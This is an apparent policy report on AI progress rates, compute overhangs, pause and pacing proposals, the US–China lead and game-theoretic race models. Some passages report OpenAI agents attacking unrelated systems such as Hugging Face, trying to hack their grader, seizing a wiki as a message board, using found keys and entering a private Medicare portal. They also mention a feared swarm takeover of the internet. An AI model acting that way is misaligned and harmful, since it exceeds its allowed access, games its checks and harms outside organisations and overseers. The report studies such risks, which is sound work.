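METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model has a two-hour time horizon if it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

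*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold per year. The 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or roughly threefold per year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

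The doubling time changes little when analysts change the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

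But a steady doubling time does not mean that AI's underlying ability grows steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, the relation between length and difficulty is close to regular, so this mainly distorts comparisons with the early years.

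The tasks also differ from much of what researchers do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI's use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

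The doubling time is evidence that progress on checkable tasks is fast and has sped up. But it comes from a period when companies were racing, and it combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms and AI-assisted research. Estimating the effect of slowing down requires a model of how these three factors depend on each other. For example, if progress is proportional to the growth of compute, halving that growth would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2.

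### The argument that moving early slows takeoff

Some people have argued that developing AI sooner makes takeoff slower. The most influential statement of this view was OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in February 2023. OpenAI used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is generally smarter than people. Altman wrote that many at the company preferred AGI to arrive early and takeoff to be gradual. They thought an early start would make coordination easier and leave less unused compute that could cause a sudden jump in capabilities.

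The argument about compute is that chips keep improving and accumulating during a pause. If developers wait five years, they can use five years' worth of new chips at once when they restart, and their models may improve abruptly. If they had kept going, each model would have used most of the compute available, and the next big improvement would have had to wait for more chips. Society would have met the same capabilities in smaller steps.

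This works only if the supply of chips grows at about the same rate whether or not AI advances. Since 2023, AI has become a main reason to build data centers. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. ronbodkin (2026) projects in *AI Takeoff* that compute will grow by about 180% a year, nearly tripling each year. Developers who moved early used up the spare compute of 2023, but their success also helped pay for a much larger supply.

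OpenAI's reasoning was partly right. A company that already spends most of its compute on research cannot suddenly multiply that amount, so the overhang in this narrow sense is small. Yet Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, because AI took over more of the research and the company probably added compute to match. Racing removes one cause of a fast takeoff by using up an overhang, but it strengthens others. We cannot tell from the build-out how many chips companies would have bought if AI had advanced more slowly, but they would very likely have bought fewer.

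The 2023 argument is therefore a weak reason to race now. It does show why someone planning a pause should think about how the pause will end.

### When a pause creates an overhang

A pause in AI development does not always lead to unusually fast progress later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute has this effect only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can then make up most of the lost ground.

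Suppose companies stop training new models for a year, their compute still grows by 180%, and capability depends only on training compute. At the end of the year they have 2.8 times as much compute as at the start. If they can use it all in one three-month training run, they gain in three months what would otherwise have taken twelve. The pause has delayed that level of capability by only three months, and has made the increase four times as fast. (People have still had a quiet year in which to prepare for it.)

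How much compute accumulates during a pause depends on what companies may do with their chips. The simplest pause in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* requires companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. They keep earning money and can keep buying chips, which they will use for research after the pause. A pause that also cut their revenue would leave a smaller overhang but harm companies and their customers far more.

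Algorithms can also improve during a pause, so that the same chips yield more capability. Under the customers-only rule, human engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might generate data in advance for later training. But developers discover and test many algorithms through large experiments, so a pause slows the growth of the overhang if it stops those experiments, and does little to slow it if it stops only the final training run.

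The danger is greatest if the compute limit disappears suddenly. AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement could last for years or decades, long enough for a huge amount of compute to accumulate outside AI research, and that the agreement's collapse could then set off a very fast takeoff. *AI 2040* therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a way to stop either side from racing ahead with stockpiled chips if the agreement fails. A government can avoid the sudden jump by raising a compute limit a little each month, as long as it keeps control of the timing.

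*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a badly timed pause can leave developers in a worse position when they resume. Extra time is most useful during a critical window, and nobody knows exactly when that window will come. Developers who pause too early can study only weaker models and learn less about when the danger will arrive. If they resume before the window opens, the overhang from the pause may carry them through it faster, leaving them no more time in it than they would have had without the pause, or even less. The essay argues that adjustable measures are better, such as a cap that rises at a chosen rate or a tax that can be raised or lowered.

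This is a good objection to a short, complete pause with no plan for ending it, but a weaker one to a pause that lasts through the dangerous stage or ends gradually. A government that pauses because it fears a fast takeoff, then resumes at full speed once the danger seems to have passed, may cause the fast takeoff itself, which would make its pause self-undermining.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's measures

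The most prominent recent proposals for slowing down come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

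The essay proposes that AI companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn far more from today's models. He believes that if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities, and they used the time to work on preventing misalignment, it could greatly reduce the risk.

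*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. It includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block dangerous training. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

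Anthropic took some steps of its own:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Smaller-scale research continues.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

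Amodei still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead. The November essay also admits a difficulty with Anthropic's own strategy. A leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field, so trying to make takeoff safer this way risks speeding it up.

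In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of AI Futures Project welcomes many of the proposals but would go further. Because Lifland thinks a year or two is unlikely to be enough to make superintelligence safe, he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown.

Slowing down may also reduce a company's speed less than it seems to. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that paced itself might avoid these setbacks and progress just as fast overall. That would reassure a country worried about its lead, but it would also mean that pacing does not slow takeoff.

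### How much delay the measures would cause

AI Futures Project has used a computer model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several such measures. Lifland reports results for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best people at AI research and fully automates it. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

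| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion: about a year |
| 60–90 day wait before new models do AI research | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait before new models do AI research | Superhuman AI Researcher: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |

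The figure for the cap comes from Larsen and Dean, who call it a rough estimate and assume the cap starts in January 2027. The 60–90 day estimate assumes the same starting date and a wait for every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes the developer keeps the rule throughout takeoff. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low.

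In these estimates, waiting periods delay the start of takeoff and also slow it. A 60–90 day wait delays TED-AI by more than it delays the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the time between them grows by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. With a 14-day wait, it grows by about two weeks.

#### Why a two-week wait can outweigh a six-week delay

A waiting period applies again with every new model. Suppose each new generation of AI takes 12 months of work at the speed of unaided researchers. Model A doubles their speed, model B makes them four times as fast, and model C eight times. With a two-month wait, researchers must use the previous model for two months after each new one is ready. (Before model A, they work unaided.)

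| Step | No wait | Two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 6 months | 7 months |
| From B to C | 3 months | 4 months |
| From C to the next model | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Total | 10.5 months | 13.5 months |

Each two-month wait delays progress by one month, because researchers spend the wait working at half the speed they could have reached. Over three generations, these waits add up to a three-month delay. Each one-month delay is also proportionally larger as progress accelerates. It lengthens the first step by a sixth and the last by two thirds.

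Anthropic's pretraining delay happens once, and research continues during it. The company can use the chips for experiments, and the training run can include any improvements that researchers find before it starts. By the time the run begins, this research may have made up for much of the lost time. If the company had stopped all research for six weeks, the net delay would probably have been close to six weeks.

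A delay can have benefits besides slowing capabilities. Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later than they otherwise would have. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones.

#### Why a cap has a larger effect

A cap limits research every day, not just after a new model is ready. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company would have to cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15%, less than a quarter of the original amount. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress would fall to about 52% of its previous speed if research labor stayed the same. If AI did all the research on the same limited compute, labor would shrink too, and progress would fall to about 23% of its previous speed.

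At roughly half speed, a year's progress takes two years, a delay similar to Larsen and Dean's estimate. This is only a rough check, because their estimate also depends on people, hardware and the growing contribution of AI. A cap that missed some capabilities work would slow progress less. Safety research can produce insights that improve capabilities, so Larsen and Dean count any work with capability benefits toward the cap. Outsiders would also need a way to verify what companies report.

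#### What could change the estimates

ronbodkin shows how much such forecasts depend on a single assumption. AI Futures Project assumes that AI's research judgment improves quickly. ronbodkin assumes much slower improvement in one kind of judgment, the ability to tell whether a better test result means a really better model. This moves TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029, a change of 20 months, which is larger than any delay in the table. It could also change the delays themselves, since holding back new models costs less if they add less to research.

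Both models also fix the growth of compute in advance, so they leave out two possible effects on investment. Slower progress could discourage investment and make a slowdown last longer, while racing could attract more investment and speed up further. ronbodkin considers fixed growth reasonable over about two years, for which most of the chips are probably already on order. It is a poor assumption for a ten-year slowdown.

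These weaknesses affect the exact figures more than the differences between measures. A rule that slows research continuously or after every new model should usually delay TED-AI more than postponing a single training run would, regardless of when TED-AI would otherwise arrive.

### Choosing between a cap and a waiting period

A cap on the share of compute used for research slows research at once, while a waiting period has its largest effect later, when AI does most of the research and each new model makes a big difference. AI Futures Project says that holding this share constant gains most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels. It would rather gain that time later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. Extra time at lower capability levels can still be useful if a developer needs it to protect its models from theft.

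The effect of a waiting period also scales with takeoff speed. Using an older model slows research only slightly if AI contributes little to it, but substantially if AI is driving an explosion. People who disagree about takeoff speed may therefore be able to agree on a waiting period, because those who expect a slow takeoff also expect the rule to slow research only slightly.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would keep new models out of research as they become more powerful. The two are close enough, in their view, that if one is much more feasible, advocates should push for that one.

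A cap on research compute and a waiting period leave different overhangs if they end suddenly. If Larsen and Dean's company goes from using 15% of its compute for research back to 64%, its research compute more than quadruples. It may also have bought more chips with revenue from customers during the cap. Under a waiting period, the company's chips keep working on research, but its researchers can't use its newest models yet. Ending a 60–90 day wait gives them models that are two or three months newer, so the jump is smaller.

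The longer companies wait before using new models, the larger the jump when the wait ends. AI Futures Project suggests that companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. During a fast takeoff, the models held back could be several generations ahead of those in use. Suddenly ending that rule could speed up research at least as much as lifting a cap.

A government can reduce either overhang by deciding in advance to raise the cap by a few percentage points, or shorten the wait by a week or two, at a time. A short waiting period is safer if the government doubts that it can control how the policy ends, but if it needs to slow progress immediately, it needs a cap and a plan for lifting it.

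## Estimating how racing or slowing changes the lead

The simplest way to estimate a future lead is to assume that the follower keeps a constant speed. If the leader works at half speed for a year, it loses six months of its lead. If it works at one and a half times its usual speed for a year, it gains six months.

This estimate fails because followers learn from leaders. A *spillover* is progress that a follower gains from the leader's work, through publication, imitation, distillation or theft. Let s be the share of the follower's progress that rises and falls with the leader's speed. Each month of progress that the leader gives up then shortens its lead by only 1 − s months. If s is one half, the slow year shortens the lead by three months instead of six, but the fast year also adds only three, because the follower speeds up too. So if spillovers are large enough that slowing down loses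 little lead, racing also gains little.

AI Futures Project gives spillovers as a reason for the United States to slow down even without an agreement, since Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal.

This effect takes time to appear, because a follower can keep copying what the leader has already built. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and gets half its progress from copying, and that it copies less as the gap closes. If the leader halves its speed, the follower at first keeps its pace, and the lead shrinks as fast as the simple estimate implies. After a year the lead is about three months. It would have been one month if the follower had never slowed, and four if the follower had slowed at once. Spillovers therefore reduce how much of its lead the leader loses in a long slowdown, but make little difference in one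 that lasts only a few weeks.

### What Chinese developers take from American ones

tilmanr and Schaeffer list several ways Chinese developers draw on American work besides distillation, smuggled chips and espionage: buying training environments (simulated tasks on which models practice), hiring researchers returning from the United States, and using American models to help with their own research. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and it is relatively easy to reduce.

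Distillation relies on models that American companies have released. A company can therefore reduce this spillover by delaying a release while its research continues, though it also gives up revenue.

Theft of weights is more abrupt, because the rival gets the whole model at once, however many months of work went into it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can take most of it overnight, and cites research from 2024 suggesting that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a state. On this view, slowing down to improve security can protect more of the lead than it gives up.

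The size of these spillovers is much less certain than their existence. Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Anthropic sells the kind of models that rivals distill and was arguing for tighter export controls at the time, so it has an interest in how large people think the effect is.

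### Months and capability

In *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has found since 2023. The gap has lasted longer than some experts expected. RAND, a US public policy research organization, forecast in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. On Epoch AI's index, however, the gap has never been smaller than four months.

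Kimi K3 is probably the most capable Chinese model, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Its developer, Moonshot AI, claimed it was comparable to the best American models, but it fell well short of them in the hacking test run by the British and American governments.

Even with careful measurement, the size of a lead can depend on whether it is expressed in months or in capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI separately reports that the top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading models have recently improved faster than the long-run trend, or if their releases happened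 to come in large jumps.

The gap also varies by skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

#### How speed changes the value of a month

If a measure of capability doubles every d months, a leader who is L months ahead scores 2^(L/d) times as high as the follower. METR's time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The table shows what happens to a four-month lead if racing halves that doubling time or slowing doubles it.

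| Pace | Doubling time | Ratio produced by a four-month lead | Lead needed for a ratio of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 7.2 months | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Recent pace | 3.6 months | 2.2 | 4 months |
| Racing | 1.8 months | 4.7 | 2 months |

Suppose the leader's best model has a time horizon of 27 hours. A follower four months behind would have a model with a horizon of about 12 hours if progress continued at the recent pace, or about 6 hours at the racing pace.

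The better unit depends on what the lead is for. A company that wants to spend four months testing a model before anyone else can build one needs a lead in months, and racing may not add any. A government that wants a military or commercial advantage cares more about the ratio, which racing can increase and slowing down can reduce even if the lead in months stays the same.

#### Whether the months survive

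The third column of the table assumes that the lead remains four months when progress speeds up. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that a gradual takeoff could still let one project dominate relied on a similar assumption. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because they depend on people and institutions that would not become ten times as fast.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, enough of an advantage to take over the world.) The mistake was to confuse a lead in secret ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 40 ideas that its follower lacks. If the follower gains 10 ideas a month, it needs four months to reach the leader's present position. If general progress becomes ten times as fast and the follower gains 100 ideas a month, it needs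 only 12 days.

Kokotajlo compares the competitors to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway. If each relies on its own engine, the second car stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. But suppose 90% of the first car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, representing discoveries that everyone can use. Then the distance grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

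The last two columns of the table show these two cases. If each developer makes its own discoveries, a four-month lead stays at four months and the ratio rises from 2.2 to 4.7. If both benefit equally from shared discoveries, the ratio stays near 2.2 and the lead shrinks to two months. Kokotajlo concluded that the original argument was wrong, but still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably dominate.

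Some leaks may now speed up along with AI. A follower that uses the leader's models for research gets more help whenever those models improve, and a follower that distills them gets better answers to train on. Spying by humans doesn't automatically speed up in this way. A developer that keeps its best models private can therefore more easily meet the original condition, that leaks must not speed up as much as progress.

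### The American compute advantage

*America First* points out that the case for coordinating a slowdown with China rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake the United States. In an October 2026 analysis for Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States can slow its research without being overtaken because its main advantage is compute. Parrack estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

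Other estimates are slightly lower. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which also gives about seven to one.

Both countries divide their chips among many companies, so one company's advantage over another is smaller. Parrack puts a leading American lab's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. With more compute, a lab can run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research does not become 3.5 times as fast. If both labs have equally capable models, Parrack estimates that the American lab's research would be perhaps 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5.

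The lab could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute. It could also increase its lead by using twice as much research compute as its counterpart, and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

These figures allow a rough check of Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap on research compute. Suppose the American lab obeys the cap while the Chinese lab spends 64% of its own compute on research, like the uncapped company in their example. The American lab would then have about 18% less research compute than the Chinese lab and progress about 10% more slowly, losing roughly a month of lead per year before counting spillovers. A cap of about 18% would give the two labs equal research compute. If the American compute advantage is smaller than Parrack thinks, the cap would have to be higher to keep them equal.

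Parrack's estimate also suggests how large spillovers might be. A Chinese lab that did research 1.9 times slower and learned nothing from American work would fall about 17 months further behind every three years. But Chinese models have stayed between 4 and 14 months behind since 2023. Spillovers could explain the difference if they supply almost half of Chinese progress. That share is probably closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because compute gave less of a speed advantage when AI did little of the research, and Chinese labs may use their chips more efficiently.

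Even if American and Chinese models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Parrack suggests this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. If China used half its compute for research and one American lab used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for other uses.

#### Three objections

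Parrack considers three ways in which the compute argument could fail.

**China could pool its compute while American companies remain divided.** According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, progress depends on how much compute a single project has. That analysis estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China has about 10% today, a national project that pooled all of it would rival a leading American company.

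Parrack answers that each American frontier lab could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. Based on the older shares, this would take a third of Google's compute and at least half of OpenAI's, so "small" seems optimistic. The United States would still have far more compute in total, but might need to pool some of it to keep its lead in research.

**Export controls could fail during the slowdown.** A limit on research need not directly reduce American companies' share of computing capacity, because they could still buy chips. But the current ratio of American to Chinese capacity protects the lead only briefly, because total capacity is growing so quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate, next year's additions will be one and a half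 times everything installed today. If China received a quarter of those additions and the United States received the rest, the ratio would fall from nine to one to about four to one within a year. The compute argument therefore depends on continued control of the chip supply.

**The United States could lose its lead by accident.** A country that paces itself can move compute from customers back to research when a rival gets too close, and it keeps its advantage in the number of AI copies it can run. But it may not notice the danger in time, because a rival may keep its best model secret or make a sudden gain by stealing weights. Nine American copies would be ample protection if each Chinese copy were much less capable or easier to defeat, but nine copies of a weaker American model might not be. A pacing policy therefore needs a margin large enough to cover the delay in detecting a rival's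 progress.

### When racing loses time

Racing can also set a developer back by months if haste leads to accidents. Parrack's main example is OpenAI, where failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release caused delays of weeks to months. Besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about misaligned agent activity.

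A racing company that works 20% faster than a careful one loses its whole advantage if accidents stop its work for two months a year. If accidents stop its work for three months, the careful company makes more progress. Racing would then shorten the lead and pacing would lengthen it even if the rival never reacts, which is the reinforcing pattern.

OpenAI's setbacks are not strong evidence that this has already happened to the United States. A canceled release costs revenue, but the company may still use the model for research, and rivals cannot distill it without access. Other American labs also kept working. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index in November. A country with several strong labs can keep its lead when one has to stop, unless an accident leads the government to stop them all.

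It is also unclear how many of these setbacks a slower pace would have prevented. A company could use the extra time to secure its test environments, but if it only develops the same unsafe system more slowly, it may have the same accident later. An adviser who counts avoided setbacks as a benefit of slowing down should identify the precautions that would prevent them.

### How a lead could reinforce itself

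Spillovers tend to shrink a lead, but success can also make further success easier. Wang notes that American labs earn far more than Chinese ones and use the money to attract talented engineers, many of them from China. Better access to compute also attracts researchers.

Sytsma (2026) models this process for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI technology, its use across the economy, and hardware.

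When hardware is plentiful, the model's central feedback has two parts. Wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. Let x be the gap in technology and z the gap in use. After any temporary head start has ended, they change as follows:

rate of change of x = βz − ax

rate of change of z = ρx − bz

Here β measures how much wider use improves technology, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. The terms a and b are the rates at which the follower closes each gap, by copying or by adopting AI more widely. If a and b are both positive, the lead grows when βρ is greater than ab and fades when it is smaller.

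In Sytsma's example, a is 0.14 per year, so the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. Suppose b is also 0.14. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the feedback is weaker than the catch-up and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, even a small lead grows, eventually doubling about every 12 years.

Current AI may spread much faster than this. A follower that gets half its progress from copying at a gap of seven months, as in the example at the start of this section, has a catch-up rate of about 0.86 per year. With b still at 0.14, the product βρ would have to be about six times as large as in Sytsma's example for the lead to sustain itself. Strong spillovers make lasting dominance harder to achieve but do not rule it out.

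The model includes other routes to dominance. In an intelligence explosion, the technology gap can grow even if AI is not used more widely. The leader can also spend its AI income on chips, which allow it to use more AI, learn more and earn more. A chip shortage can then protect the leader, because the poorer follower cannot expand as quickly.

Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. The gap closed under some combinations, and a modest lead became extreme under others. A follower had much more influence if it acted while the gap was small, and had little chance of stopping an intelligence explosion that had already produced a large gap.

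The model assumes that AI can replace human labor perfectly and that developers can deploy it reliably. It leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and therefore most of the reasons for slowing down. It can help estimate how a slowdown would change the lead, but it can't be used to judge whether racing would be worth the risk.

The choice of how to slow down should depend on why the lead is growing. If it grows through wide use and reinvested income, a cap on research that still lets companies serve customers could preserve much of it. Moving chips from research to serving customers might even strengthen it. But the same cap would weaken a lead that grows because AI improves AI, and the United States would give up more of its capability advantage with each month of delay.

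### Telling erosion from reinforcement

Sytsma recommends monitoring how quickly AI use is growing, how much each side invests in hardware, and how much wider use improves the models. The table adds two observations about copying and the lead.

| Observation | If leads erode | If leads reinforce themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in months as progress speeds up | Shrinks | Stays level or grows |
| Leader's share of new compute | Falls as the follower catches up | Rises with the leader's AI income |
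| Models with more users | Improve no faster than others | Improve faster because of the extra data |
| Follower's progress after losing access to the leader's models | Slows sharply | Changes little, because copying was already weak |

The gap in months somewhat supports reinforcement. The doubling time for METR's time horizon has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, yet recent estimates of the Chinese lag are still close to Epoch AI's seven-month average. If that lag also applies to METR's tasks, the leader's time horizon has grown from twice the follower's to nearly four times. But the export controls and distillation crackdown that Ahmed describes may have kept the gap from shrinking. The average four-month lag of open-weight models in 2026 also fits the opposite view.

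Data on compute show no clear reinforcement of the American lead. According to the Carnegie Endowment, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, but the lead is fragile because of domestic constraints such as the electricity grid. The 72% share that Bogaart and colleagues report is a different measure, but it does not suggest a sharp rise. America's largest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters this year, so a stronger trend could appear soon.

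Restricting access would test spillovers most directly. If American companies cut off distillation and Chinese progress slows over the next six months, while China's chip supply and spending stay on trend, copying was probably important. If Chinese labs continue at the same speed, each month of American slowing will probably shorten the lead by close to a month. The test would work best if companies recorded when they closed each channel, because a follower can keep learning for months from answers it has already collected.

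## Predicting how rivals will respond

A follower that depends on the leader's work has to slow down when the leader does, but it can also choose to change its speed. If the leader speeds up, the follower may speed up too out of fear, or it may decide that continuing is hopeless or too dangerous. The follower's choice largely determines which of the four response patterns applies.

Economists use game theory to analyze how rivals respond to each other. Some games have several equilibria, which are sets of strategies in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. In such a game, the same two countries might either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

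### Why close rivals cut safety

Most formal work on AI races builds on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarizes. In the model, each team starts with a certain capability and can give up some of it to be safer. The team with the most capability left wins, and its level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would be equally bad for everyone. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as its own, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as disaster.

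If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety in equilibrium equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the follower would cut its own safety far enough to win. With an enmity of 0.6, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.6 lets the leader be completely safe. The leader therefore becomes less careful as the follower catches up.

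Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast three racing companies develop AI. In the model, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research compute, set at the level that serves all three best, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, the other two slow down only part of the way to that pace, and the risk falls much less.

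In Gan's model, companies race because each wants the commercial prize for finishing first and because each counts only its own losses from a catastrophe that would ruin all of them. The contest for the prize explains about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and about 44% if it is 25%. These figures are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The model provides better evidence that one company's restraint is a poor substitute for a common rule than it does about how hard real companies would race.

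### Pacing along a safety threshold

In both of these models, companies choose once and cannot react to each other later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

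There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies face a yearly risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A pause doesn't remove this risk until the threshold has caught up with that company.

A company's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed, and shrink at rate β when its rival does. If both do, each company's profits grow at rate α − β.

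Suppose the companies are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If they pace themselves together at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no hazard. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth but exposes them to the hazard, so they do at least as well pacing together as racing together when the hazard is at least that much. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10 a year, that minimum hazard is 5% a year.

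A hazard of 5% a year gives a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Two companies that cared only about profit would both prefer to race at any risk below that, so their agreement to race would not be evidence that racing was safe.

With a constant hazard, 5% is also the point at which lasting restraint becomes possible in equilibrium, but it is not the point at which racing stops. A leader whose rival will race anyway loses β to the rival's progress whatever it does. By slowing to the threshold, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth, which is more than (1 − g)(α − β). Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds this larger figure. If α is 30% a year and β is 20%, there are three regions:

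| Hazard above the threshold | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% a year | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the result depends on expectations. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the leader slows down and lets the follower catch up. The leader benefits from slowing down if the follower then paces itself too, but ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had never slowed if the follower keeps racing.

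Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two boundaries fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. A leader that shares its safety research may therefore make its rival less interested in racing, as well as reducing the danger directly.

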